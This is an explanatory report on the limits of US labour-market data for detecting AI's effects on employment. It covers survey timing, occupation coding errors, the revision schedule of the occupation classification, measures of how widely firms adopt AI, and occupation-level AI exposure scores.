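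Some economists still compare the yearly figures for more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT. Pooling survey data across years shrinks and delays a real effect, and it can also create a false one. If an occupation shrank suddenly in the summer of 2021, the estimates would show it continuing to shrink until May 2024, and a researcher could easily attribute the last two years of that decline to AI. BLS also updates older pay data by assuming that pay in a detailed occupation moves like pay in a broader group, so the estimates would miss part of a pay cut in one occupation.

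Changes in method also cause jumps in the estimates. The May 2021 estimates were the first to use the MB3 method and the first to rely entirely on the current occupation codes, so any comparison with 2019 or 2020 is affected by both changes. *OES Time Series Data Overview*, which explains how the data company Lightcast turns the survey into a time series, reports large and inexplicable shifts from year to year and attributes them to hidden changes in how BLS runs the survey. Finding and correcting these shifts was the hardest part of the work.

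### Hiring in the tax records

If the insurer had not replaced a clerk who resigned, JOLTS would record one separation and no hire. BLS published the August 2026 figures fairly quickly, on September 29, but a fall in the hiring of young clerks would make only a small difference to a figure covering all of finance and insurance.

The LEHD programme records workers' ages and is far more complete than employer surveys. The Census Bureau builds it from the quarterly wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance, which it links to workers through their Social Security numbers. It publishes the resulting tables of employment, hires, separations and earnings as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Bureau working paper, uses these tables to study workers aged 22 to 24. It treats each industry in each state as a unit and compares the fifth of units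 most exposed to AI with the rest.

In the most exposed industries, hiring of young workers fell as soon as ChatGPT came out and did not return to its earlier level. After regression adjustment, their employment fell by 12% over the next ten quarters, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes most of the fall to reduced hiring. The hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. An industry that used to hire 20 young people a quarter for every 100 it employed would hire 17 or 18 at the same rate once it employed 88.

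The main doubt is about timing. Tucker also used a triple difference, which compares the change in the gap between young and older workers in exposed industries with the change in that gap elsewhere. Some of these estimates show that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, perhaps because of remote work or because workers in exposed occupations had become better educated. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. But interest rates don't explain the rapid fall in hiring. New jobs for young workers dropped abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with those for older workers in the same industries.

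Meng and Chen extended the comparison to the end of 2025 and then applied it to earlier downturns. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% in others, compared with the year before ChatGPT. Their triple difference, which compares these changes with those for workers aged 35 to 44, gives a relative fall of about 16%. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for 2008–09, both before ChatGPT existed.

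This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the pattern as a sign of AI, because the industries that now score as exposed may be ones that cut junior jobs in any downturn. But the recent fall came without a recession, and employment of older workers in exposed industries held up, whereas it fell in both earlier episodes. The recent gap is also larger than the typical range in periods without a downturn. However, when Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, they got a gap that large about 12% of the time, which is too often to call the result unusual.

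They also found that counting short jobs changes how much of the decline in employment appears to come from hiring rather than from people leaving. Someone who starts in January and leaves in March is both a hire and a separation, but does not change employment at the end of the quarter. Tucker's conclusion about hiring is therefore less secure than the fall in employment itself.

The LEHD tables don't record occupation, so both studies had to measure exposure by industry when using them. Meng and Chen scored each industry by averaging the exposure scores of its occupations, weighted using the occupation survey. This puts a 23-year-old caretaker at an insurance company in the exposed group and a 23-year-old clerk at a hospital probably outside it. If half of the young workers in exposed industries and a fifth of those elsewhere have exposed occupations, a 10% cut in those occupations would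 lower young employment by 5% in exposed industries and 2% in the others, a gap of three points. Meng and Chen also compared occupations directly, using the household survey. The relative fall among young workers was about 12% in that comparison, but it shrank to 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

### Unemployment claims

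Unemployment insurance claims are published every week, sooner than any of the other figures, and in some states they include occupations, but they cover only people who apply. The self-employed and people without recent employment are generally ineligible. Beech notes that many eligible workers do not know they qualify and that some employers discourage claims to keep their taxes down. BLS estimates that in some years most unemployed people did not apply.

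California gives the most detailed picture. People who file an unemployment insurance claim there choose their last occupation from a list. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) gives each occupation two exposure scores. One measures how many of its tasks a language model could do in half the time, and the other measures how much people use Anthropic's Claude for those tasks. The paper counts claims from occupations in the top quarter of scores, such as software developers and customer service representatives, and from those in the bottom quarter, such as truck drivers.

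Researchers found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from California's highly AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3% in 2023–25, which the researchers report was not a statistically significant rise. Among people with a bachelor's degree, however, claims from these occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still at about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from exposed workers rose by more than half after ChatGPT's release and stayed high.

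July 2023 seems early for AI to have had so large an effect, and technology companies were then shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants had also begun to rise several months before ChatGPT was released. Hyman and colleagues accept that the 2023 rise probably reflects the end of the pandemic boom. They find it harder to explain why claims remained high in 2025 and 2026, but they do not attribute this to AI because they lack data on which firms use it.

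They also tested whether unemployment claims would reveal an AI-related layoff. They picked six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and took the dates from the legally required layoff notices. Claims from these employers' workers had been about 100 a week, jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks, with a disproportionate share from exposed occupations. About 58% of the people laid off filed a claim within ten weeks, after an adjustment for normal turnover.

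Unemployment claims register a mass layoff, but a single layoff adds few claims compared with the state total. A layoff of 1,000 people would lead to about 580 claims. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), which is updated monthly, reports that workers in highly exposed occupations in California filed about 49,800 claims in October 2026, 700 fewer than in September. The Lab considers a change of that size ordinary. Its other exposure score, which uses Claude data, gives 64,500 claims for October, so the choice of score changes the count far more than a month of layoffs does.

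Unemployment claims also miss reduced hiring, so the absence of a surge in California doesn't contradict Tucker's findings. Hyman and his co-authors found no unusual increase in claims from young people in exposed occupations, which did not surprise them because young people are less likely to claim. Nationally, Berger reported fewer than 200,000 new claims a week in late September 2026. That is a sign of very few layoffs, but the number would be just as low if employers had stopped recruiting juniors.

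### Workers and employers outside the figures

All these sources leave out most people who work for themselves. The payroll survey excludes the self-employed, as well as farm and private household workers. The occupation survey also excludes owners of unincorporated firms, and employers do not file wage records for contractors. If a publisher stops commissioning a freelance illustrator and uses an image generator, none of these sources records a drop in employment. If the publisher dismisses a staff illustrator and hires her back as a contractor, they record a lost job although she is still working. Tax returns cover contractors' income, but Beech reports that researchers wait a year or more for them.

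The share of sampled employers responding to the payroll survey fell from 62% in 2015 to 42% in 2025, according to GAO, a steeper fall than in the household survey. BLS has studied how this affects accuracy but has not released the results, because of problems such as difficulty linking the survey to more complete records. It has since begun a new study, and GAO recommended that it publish an assessment.

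The payroll survey has already lost detail. BLS lowered its target for the number of estimates it publishes from the survey each month from 25,450 in 2020 to 22,900 in 2025, and it missed its targets in three of those six years. It no longer publishes employment in breakfast cereal manufacturing, for example. That series hardly matters for measuring the effect of AI, but an early effect would be easiest to spot in narrow industries, and their estimates are the first to be dropped when samples shrink. Officials also told GAO that funding constraints could delay plans to let households answer online.

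### Adding occupations to existing records

The Congressional Research Service describes a proposal to add occupation questions to JOLTS, which would produce monthly figures on hiring by occupation long before the occupation survey could show a change. But JOLTS samples 16,000 workplaces and there are some 830 occupations, so the sample for each occupation would be tiny. If the average workplace employed people in ten occupations, an average occupation would be present in fewer than 200 of the sampled workplaces, most of which would hire no one for it in a given month. Unless BLS also enlarged the sample, the questions would work only for broad groups, such as office and administrative jobs.

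Adding job titles to the wage records, which employers already file for nearly every employee each quarter, looks more promising. Beech reports that a growing number of states now also collect job titles, hours or work locations. If every state collected job titles and the Census Bureau added them to LEHD, the clerk's dismissal could appear by occupation and age in early 2027, about three years before the occupation survey fully reflects it. Data on hours would also help by showing when an employer shortens its clerks' working week without cutting jobs.

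A job title alone may not identify a worker's occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies workers by what they do, and gives "project manager" as an example of a title that could belong to several occupations. In its occupation survey, staff assign the codes using the titles and duties that employers report. If wage records included titles but not duties, someone would have to guess the occupation, and the guesses would be worst for jobs whose duties are changing while their titles stay the same.

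## Occupation codes and changes inside jobs

Every official count of clerks or nurses begins with someone reading a job description and choosing a code for it. Federal agencies that publish figures by occupation must use codes from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, the SOC has 867 detailed occupations in 23 major groups, and each definition begins with duties that everyone in the occupation must perform.

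### How a job gets its code

A job is what one person does, and an occupation is a group of jobs that share certain tasks. Coders classify jobs by the work done, so a "coronary care unit staff nurse" counts as a registered nurse. If a job fits two occupations, coders choose the one that needs more skill. If the skill levels are about equal, they choose the one that takes up more of the worker's time.

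This rule can hide a large change in a job. Suppose an office worker spends 90% of her week typing in invoices and the rest analysing spending. The coder judges the analysis more skilled, so the worker counts as an analyst. If software takes over the typing and she analyses spending full time, she still counts as an analyst, although most of her work has changed.

The rule for classifying supervisors can also make employment appear to shift between occupations. In office, sales, production and several other groups, people count as supervisors only if they supervise for at least 80% of their time. A team leader who supervises clerks for 70% of the week and processes claims for the rest therefore counts as a clerk. If AI takes over the claims work and she supervises all week, the figures will show one fewer clerk and one more supervisor, though nobody has been hired or dismissed.

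In household surveys, coders see a job title and a very brief description of the main duties. They usually can't go back to the respondent, whereas they can often ask an employer for details. Household surveys therefore report occupations in less detail than employer surveys do.

### Coding errors that look like career changes

Cantor and Esposito's *Evaluating Interviewer Style for Collecting Industry and Occupation Information* describes a 1975 test in which 32% of people in the household survey had a different detailed occupation code from one month to the next. When interviewers asked directly about changes, only about 2.5% of people reported one. A review of the original answers attributed about 70% of the code changes to wording, coders' mistakes and similar causes. The remaining code changes would still mean that almost 10% of people changed occupation in a month, nearly four times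 the share who reported a change, and the 70% estimate may be too low.

A single word in a job description can change the occupation code. Cantor and Esposito had Census Bureau coders listen to tapes of interviews and code the jobs again. One coder heard "school day care assistant", which pointed to a teaching job, where the interviewer had written "after school day care assistant", which pointed to child care. Coders agreed with each other about 95% of the time in routine checks, but the Bureau penalised those who disagreed with the majority and did not check whether the majority was right.

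Even 95% accuracy in occupation coding would be too low for following people over time. If a coder has a 5% chance of error each month, a bookkeeper who never changes jobs has a nearly 10% chance of appearing to change occupation between two months (1 − 0.95²). One mistake between two correct codes creates two false moves, one out of bookkeeping and one back.

Interviewers now ask whether a person's employer or duties have changed. If neither has, the old occupation code carries over, which prevents most false month-to-month changes of occupation among people who stay in the same job. But people who report a change are coded again, and so is everyone at the fifth interview, after the eight-month break.

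In *Confused about Careers?* (2025), Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers used the switch between the two methods to estimate how often coders mistake each occupation for another. Correcting for these errors reduced the measured share of workers who changed occupation within a year from 45% to about 20%, and from over 60% to about 50% among those who had changed employer. *Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle* (2023) applied a similar correction to moves between major groups by people who had been out of work, and their rate of occupation change fell by about 11 percentage points. A study using uncorrected data to track where displaced clerks go next would therefore count many coding errors as changes of occupation.

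Miscoding affects head counts less, because people wrongly coded into an occupation partly offset those wrongly coded out of it. But it still blurs comparisons between occupations. If employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and not at all in others, and a tenth of the people in each group belonged in the other, the figures would show falls of 9% and 1%, a gap of eight points instead of ten. The actual distortion in a broad comparison is probably smaller, since Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues found that coders tend to confuse occupations with similar tasks, which are likely to have similar exposure. The risk of distortion is greater when comparing two occupations with similar tasks.

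### The ten-year list

The US government first issued the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. Between revisions, coders put workers who fit no defined occupation into residual categories with names ending in "All Other". Data scientists were in "Mathematical Occupations - All Other" until the 2018 revision gave them their own code, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that category had grown by 5,000 people before then, the published figures would not have shown how many of the 5,000 were data scientists.

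The next version of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) is due in 2028, and the Office of Management and Budget, which approves the list, intends to consider revisions every ten years after that. The timetable in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* begins with a request for public suggestions that closed in August 2024 and ends with a final list in 2027. The public will have another chance to comment, but much of the groundwork for a list that may last until 2038 was done less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

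The occupation survey will take longer still. If BLS keeps to the timetable of the last revision, the first estimates based entirely on the 2028 codes will cover May 2031 and come out in spring 2032.

To get its own code, a new occupation must also be large enough for surveys to detect. There is no fixed minimum size, because a small occupation concentrated in one industry can be easier to measure than a larger one scattered across the economy. New kinds of work that are scattered, as many jobs created by AI might be, could go a long time without a code.

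### Converting old codes into new ones

After a revision of the occupation codes, researchers who want a continuous series need a conversion table, often called a crosswalk, which gives the share of workers in each old occupation who belong in each new one. One way to find these shares is to code the same workers under both lists.

Suppose an old list of occupations had "records clerks" and "office analysts", and a new one has "data-entry clerks" and "information analysts". In 2028, statisticians code a sample of workers using both lists. They find that 60% of records clerks are data-entry clerks on the new list, while the other 40% and all the office analysts are information analysts. But in 2024, before AI spread through these offices, 75% of records clerks did data entry.

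| | 2024 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records clerks (old code) | 110,000 | 100,000 | −9% |
| Office analysts (old code) | 40,000 | 50,000 | +25% |
| Data-entry clerks, converted with the 2028 shares | 66,000 | 60,000 | −9% |
| Data-entry clerks, true number | 82,500 | 60,000 | −27% |
| Information analysts, converted with the 2028 shares | 84,000 | 90,000 | +7% |
| Information analysts, true number | 67,500 | 90,000 | +33% |
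| All of them together | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0% |

The converted series shows a third of the true loss of data-entry jobs because it applies the 2028 shares to 2024. This is accurate only if the mix of work inside the old occupation stayed the same, and AI would be likely to change that mix.

The alternative is to merge every occupation affected by the revision into one group. This needs no assumption about shares, but in this case it shows no change. *A New Approach to Industry and Occupation Recoding in the CPS* uses this method to create broad categories that run from 1976 to the present. Merging can lose a lot of detail. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares a government dictionary of jobs from 1977, with 12,374 detailed codes, with a 2018 database that has 974. Only 302 occupations remain once both use the same list.

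### When the tasks change and the title stays

Even a perfect code would show only a person's occupation. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, argues that one title covers very different jobs at the same time, and that when an occupation shrinks, its tasks continue in others. This is a reason to be careful with falling head counts. If a company dismisses its bookkeeper and has the sales staff handle invoices with an AI tool, the figures show the loss of a bookkeeper but not the bookkeeping that the sales staff now do.

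The main American record of tasks is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists more than 20,000 tasks across over 900 occupations. Researchers base most AI exposure scores on it. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) explains that O\*NET's questionnaires give workers a list of tasks already linked to their occupation and ask how important each one is. This works well for finding out that an old task has become less important, but poorly for discovering new tasks.

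Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, point to O\*NET's small samples and infrequent updates. O\*NET has an average of 71 observations per occupation, all from a single point in time. In the late 2024 version they examined, some occupations had last been surveyed in 2006. O\*NET may stop recruiting respondents for an occupation once it expects at least 15 completed responses to each of its three questionnaires.

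Researchers can detect only large changes with samples this small. Suppose half of the workers in an occupation do a certain task, and all 71 respondents answer the question about it. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors used for the household survey, the share would have to move by about 23 percentage points between two rounds before a researcher could expect to detect the change.

Updates to each occupation are also far apart. The schedule in O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows that in most years up to 2024, O\*NET updated about 100 of its 881 occupations with data from workers and experts, or each occupation roughly once every nine years. Updates have since become more frequent. According to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release updated 208 occupations in this way and listed emerging tasks for 49. Other parts of the database, including the data on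 work styles and vocational interests, now rely partly on machine learning, so a researcher comparing old and new values in those parts could mistake a change of method for a change in the work.

Interviews might fill some of the gaps. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) built task lists for six occupations from interviews with 132 workers. The lists included 79 tasks missing from O\*NET and matched 75% of the 118 tasks O\*NET had, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). When tested on reports from other workers, the interview lists covered 89% of the tasks and O\*NET's covered 79%. Using the fuller lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others.

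But the 79 extra tasks do not measure how much AI has changed these jobs. A summary of the research attributed only five new or altered tasks to AI, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Most of the others may be long-standing tasks that O\*NET never recorded. To measure change, the researchers would have to repeat the interviews later with the same method.

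BLS also runs an Occupational Requirements Survey, which asks employers about the physical and mental demands of jobs to help the government judge disability claims. The Congressional Research Service notes suggestions that the survey could collect more on how AI changes jobs. But employers may not know how much work their staff hand to a chatbot.

### Work that has no code

Technologies also create kinds of work that occupation lists do not yet include. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller (2024) traced such work back to 1940 using an index that the Census Bureau keeps for matching the job titles people report to occupation codes. They compared successive editions and counted titles that appeared for the first time as new work. They estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

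Until 1980, new work was mostly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations. Since then it has been mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. New job titles appeared faster in occupations where inventions complemented what workers produced, and more slowly where inventions automated their tasks. So occupations that lose tasks to AI may also be slow to gain new kinds of work, although this pattern comes from eight decades of other technologies.

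The method works well for studying past changes but is too slow for AI, since a new job title has to be added to the index before it can be counted. In the meantime, official figures will probably show job losses more clearly than gains. If AI costs 1,000 claims clerks their jobs and creates 1,000 jobs checking the output of AI systems, all the losses appear under one code. The new jobs are spread among paralegals, software developers and several "All Other" categories, where they look like ordinary growth.

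### Why industry counts cannot fill the gap

The factory work that American manufacturers contracted out to staffing firms in the 1990s shows how an industry count can mislead about an occupation.

Suppose factories employ 1,000 assemblers at the start of the decade. By the end they employ 900 directly and use another 150 from staffing agencies. The number of assemblers has risen 5%, to 1,050, but the number employed in manufacturing has fallen 10%, because the agency workers' jobs are counted in employment services. An economist looking only at manufacturing might well blame robots for the fall. The occupation survey, which codes agency workers by what they do, would eventually show the rise in assemblers.

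### Faster revisions and broken series

Some observers want the SOC revised more often than every ten years. This would have given data scientists a code sooner, and would move new AI work out of the "All Other" categories while the technology was still spreading. China's government adds occupations to its list more quickly, though recognising an occupation is easier than counting the people in it. In September 2026 it recognised 11 new occupations, including technicians for AI-driven robots, and 23 new specialties within existing ones, according to People's Daily Online's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026).

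Revising the codes more often would make estimates harder to compare over time, and the problem would be severe in the occupation survey. If BLS adopted new codes in November 2028 and again in November 2033, only the estimates for May 2031, 2032 and 2033 would rest entirely on the 2028 codes, and any two of them would share some survey responses. With ten years between revisions, five pairs of estimates three years apart would share none, starting with May 2031 and May 2034.

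How much a revision disrupts a data series also depends on the kind of change. If a new occupation comes entirely out of one old code, adding the pieces back together restores the old series exactly. The trouble in the records clerk example came from moving part of one occupation into another. BLS already asks that occupations proposed for 2028 be easy to convert to the 2018 list, and the SOC's principles call for continuity as far as possible. Agencies could subdivide existing codes every few years and save larger rearrangements for the ten-year revision. But each subdivision would still need enough workers for a survey to find, and many new kinds of work draw people from several old occupations.

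## Measuring which jobs and firms use AI

Job counts would not show who uses AI even if every worker had the right occupation code, so researchers have to add that information afterwards. Some ask firms or workers whether they use AI, then compare the answers with job counts for the same industry, state or size of firm. Others score each occupation's exposure to AI and attach the scores to the occupation codes.

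### What the Census Bureau asks firms

Most American figures on firms' use of AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Every two weeks the bureau surveys one of six panels of about 200,000 businesses each, so a business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year.

The U.S. Census Bureau has used two questionnaires for BTOS, which is why accounts of what the survey asks about AI differ. The regular one, *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* (2025), has one question about current use, with the answers yes, no and do not know, and one about whether the business expects to use AI in the next six months. The longer one adds the AI supplement, which has questions on replaced tasks and total employment. The supplement also lists 15 business functions, from human resources to distribution, and asks which of them used AI, what employees used generative AI for and what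 the business had changed in order to use AI.

Firms received the AI supplement only between November 17, 2025 and February 8, 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Each panel received it once in those twelve weeks, so researchers cannot use the answers to see how a firm's use of AI deepened. In September 2026 the Bureau proposed adding three AI questions to the regular questionnaire for firms that report using AI, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). They cover generative AI, AI's effect on the number of employees and, in a new question, its effect on new employees. The new question would probably help most, because much of the adjustment so far seems to have been in hiring.

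Even the yes-or-no question changed twice within a year. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". An insurer whose marketing staff wrote advertisements with ChatGPT could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reported that the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once.

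The new wording raised reported AI use proportionally much more in some industries than in others. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that the rate jumped by 159% (7.5 percentage points) in manufacturing and 47% (10.6 points) in professional services. Those figures imply that professional services firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, and less than three times as likely under the new. Anyone who treated the two series as one would conclude that manufacturers had more than doubled their use of AI in a few weeks.

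The second change came on October 19, 2026, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison wondered whether the new language would affect the answers. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of businesses were now unsure, compared with the 10–11% that Allen found in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. If all the additional unsure firms would otherwise have said yes, the measured adoption rate would be about three points too low.

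The Bureau also runs the Annual Business Survey, which covers research, innovation and emerging technologies. Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and others have based studies on its 2019 edition, including one on automation and the workforce, according to Census Bureau slides published by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2024). A yearly survey is better at showing how adopters differ from other firms than at showing when an effect began, because one reading a year cannot show whether hiring fell just before or just after a firm bought an AI system. According to The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026), the Annual Business Survey will absorb a separate survey of business research and development, and the Bureau had to change some questions to combine the two.

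### The latest rate and its likely error

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of BTOS results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 24.6% of businesses reported using AI in the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, the last before the change of name. The rate was 17.3% in November 2025, when the broader question was new. Firms had predicted the rise quite well. Between December and May, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 20% to 23% expected to use AI within six months.

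Allen counted about 20,000 replies per survey in late 2025, out of 200,000 businesses. The standard error of the national rate is therefore only about 0.3 percentage points (taking the design effect as 1). The low response rate could cause a much larger error. If 11% of the firms that use AI replied and 10% of the firms that don't, a true rate of 23% would appear as almost 25%. The Bureau adjusts its weights for firms that do not reply, but it cannot correct for a difference it does not observe.

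Sampling error is larger for big firms. Firms with at least 250 employees gave only about 2% of the replies in Allen's count, or about 440 per survey. If 40% of these firms use AI, their rate would have to change by about nine percentage points between two surveys before a researcher could expect to detect the change. Willison's average of six surveys, one from each panel, lowers that threshold to about four points.

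### The share of firms and the share of workers

Most firms are small, but most employees work for large ones. The table combines Allen's figures on the size of American firms with Willison's averages of AI use from the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
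| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The average rate of AI use is about 23% if every firm counts equally, almost the same as the rate for small firms. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the average to about 34%. This second figure is more relevant to employment because a decision at a large firm affects more jobs than the same decision at a small one.

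The true weighted figure is probably higher still. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used individual firms' answers from the supplement and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Over the same surveys, Willison's average for firms with at least 250 employees was only about 30%. A weighted average for all firms can exceed that only if the very largest firms use AI much more often than firms of 250 or 300 people. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate was 50–60%.

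A drawback of weighting firms by employment is that a firm with 10,000 employees counts as 10,000 workers even if only its marketing department uses AI. Among firms that used AI, 57% did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, and two-thirds used it only to assist with tasks. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

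### Why workers report more use than firms do

The Real-Time Population Survey, which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run every quarter, asks people whether they use generative AI at work. In November 2025, 41% of the workforce did. The next table compares this with other estimates from about the same time, including one from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives.

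| Survey | Who answers | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Firms | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Firms | Workers at firms where staff use AI for work tasks | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
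| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is that some surveys sample workers and others sample firms. A random sample of workers contains many employees of large firms, which use AI most, while a random sample of firms consists mostly of small ones. The wording of the question also matters. In a St. Louis Fed article, Bick, Blandin, Deming and their co-authors compared BTOS with the main European survey of firms, which lists eight AI technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Applying that ratio to the roughly 7% of American firms that used AI in production in early 2025 gives 34%, but the Census Bureau got 17% when it broadened its question.

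They attribute part of the remaining gap to the list of specific technologies. A manager who doesn't think of automatic meeting transcripts as AI might answer no to a general question about AI and yes to one about speech recognition. Excluding firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, made little difference to the gap.

Weighting and wording cannot explain everything, because the two 41% figures in the table are hard to reconcile. A firm counts in the BTOS figure if any of its staff use AI. If 41% of workers are at such firms, 41% of workers can be using AI only if everyone at those firms does and nobody elsewhere does. The surveys do not cover exactly the same workers, but that can explain little of the difference. Either many firms don't know that their staff use AI, or workers overstate their use. The executives' figure of 54% for language models fits better, but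 it still requires three-quarters of the staff at those firms to use the tools.

Allen doubts that employees' secret use of AI is still a major cause, since executives now report so much AI use. But the person who fills in BTOS may not be an executive, and one reply covers all of a company's American operations. Some answers may also reflect what people think they ought to say. Allen suggests that employees and firms may have been reluctant to admit using AI soon after ChatGPT came out, whereas senior managers may now feel pressure to claim they use it.

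Worker surveys have a different weakness, because they can count someone as an AI user after a single use. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. Estimates also vary between worker surveys. The polls Chalfant described in 2026 put weekly use at 28% of employees.

Payment records don't depend on what people remember or admit, but they miss free tools. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, twice the BTOS rate. The data seem to cover only customers of Ramp, a corporate card issuer, and those firms may well be keener on software than the average American business.

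The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) does not record workers' occupations, and worker surveys are too small to track individual firms. These gaps are the main reason most studies of AI's effect on employment use exposure scores instead of adoption figures.

### Scoring what AI could do

The best-known score comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. They took the tasks listed in O\*NET, which can be years out of date, and rated whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each one takes. In the version that Anthropic uses, a task scores 1 if an LLM alone could save that much time, 0.5 if the LLM would also need software built on top of it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

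Suppose a claims clerk spends half her time entering details from claim forms, 30% checking claims against policies in the insurer's own system, and 20% meeting customers at the front desk.

| Task | Share of time | Could an LLM halve the time? | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering details | 50% | Yes, alone | 1 | 0.50 |
| Checking claims | 30% | Yes, with extra software | 0.5 | 0.15 |
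| Meeting customers | 20% | No | 0 | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | | | 0.65 |

A plain average of the three scores, ignoring time, would be 0.5. The clerk's score also depends on the weight given to extra software. Eloundou and co-authors published versions with no weight, half weight and full weight, in which the clerk would score 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They published each version with ratings by people and with ratings by GPT-4, so every occupation has six scores.

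A score of 0.65 does not mean that AI could do 65% of the clerk's job. If AI halved the time for both of the first two tasks, she would save 40% of her week. The threshold also hides how much AI could speed up each task, since a task it could speed up by a third scores 0 and one it could finish in seconds scores 1.

### Scoring what people already use AI for

Anthropic's alternative, which it calls observed exposure, starts from records of what people do with Claude. A task counts only if Eloundou and co-authors rated it feasible and enough people use Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated, for example when a company's software sends claim forms to Claude and files the results, and half weight if a person works with Claude and stays in charge. Anthropic then averages these weights according to how much time workers spend on each task.

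If clerks use Claude to help them enter details, and hardly anyone uses it to check claims, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the insurer automated data entry completely, her observed exposure would be 0.5. Her feasibility score would be 0.65 in both cases.

Real occupations show at least as wide a gap between theoretical and observed exposure. LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure was only 33%. The theoretical share for office and administrative jobs was 90%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%, while cooks and lifeguards had none.

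Part of the gap between feasibility and observed exposure comes from tasks that AI could do but people don't use it for. Anthropic gives the example of approving drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies, which scores 1 for feasibility but which it had not seen anyone using Claude for. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can all hold back such tasks. Another part of the gap comes from how the measure is calculated. If people used Claude for every feasible task in computer and mathematical work, but always as an assistant, observed exposure would still be only about 50%. The measure also leaves out use of other companies' AI.

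A less obvious fault of the measure is that Anthropic's rule gives no weight to tasks with a feasibility score of 0, however much people use Claude for them. These tasks accounted for about 3% of Claude use. The ratings reflect the LLMs of early 2023, so the measure can leave out tasks that have become possible since then, which matter most for studying AI's latest effects.

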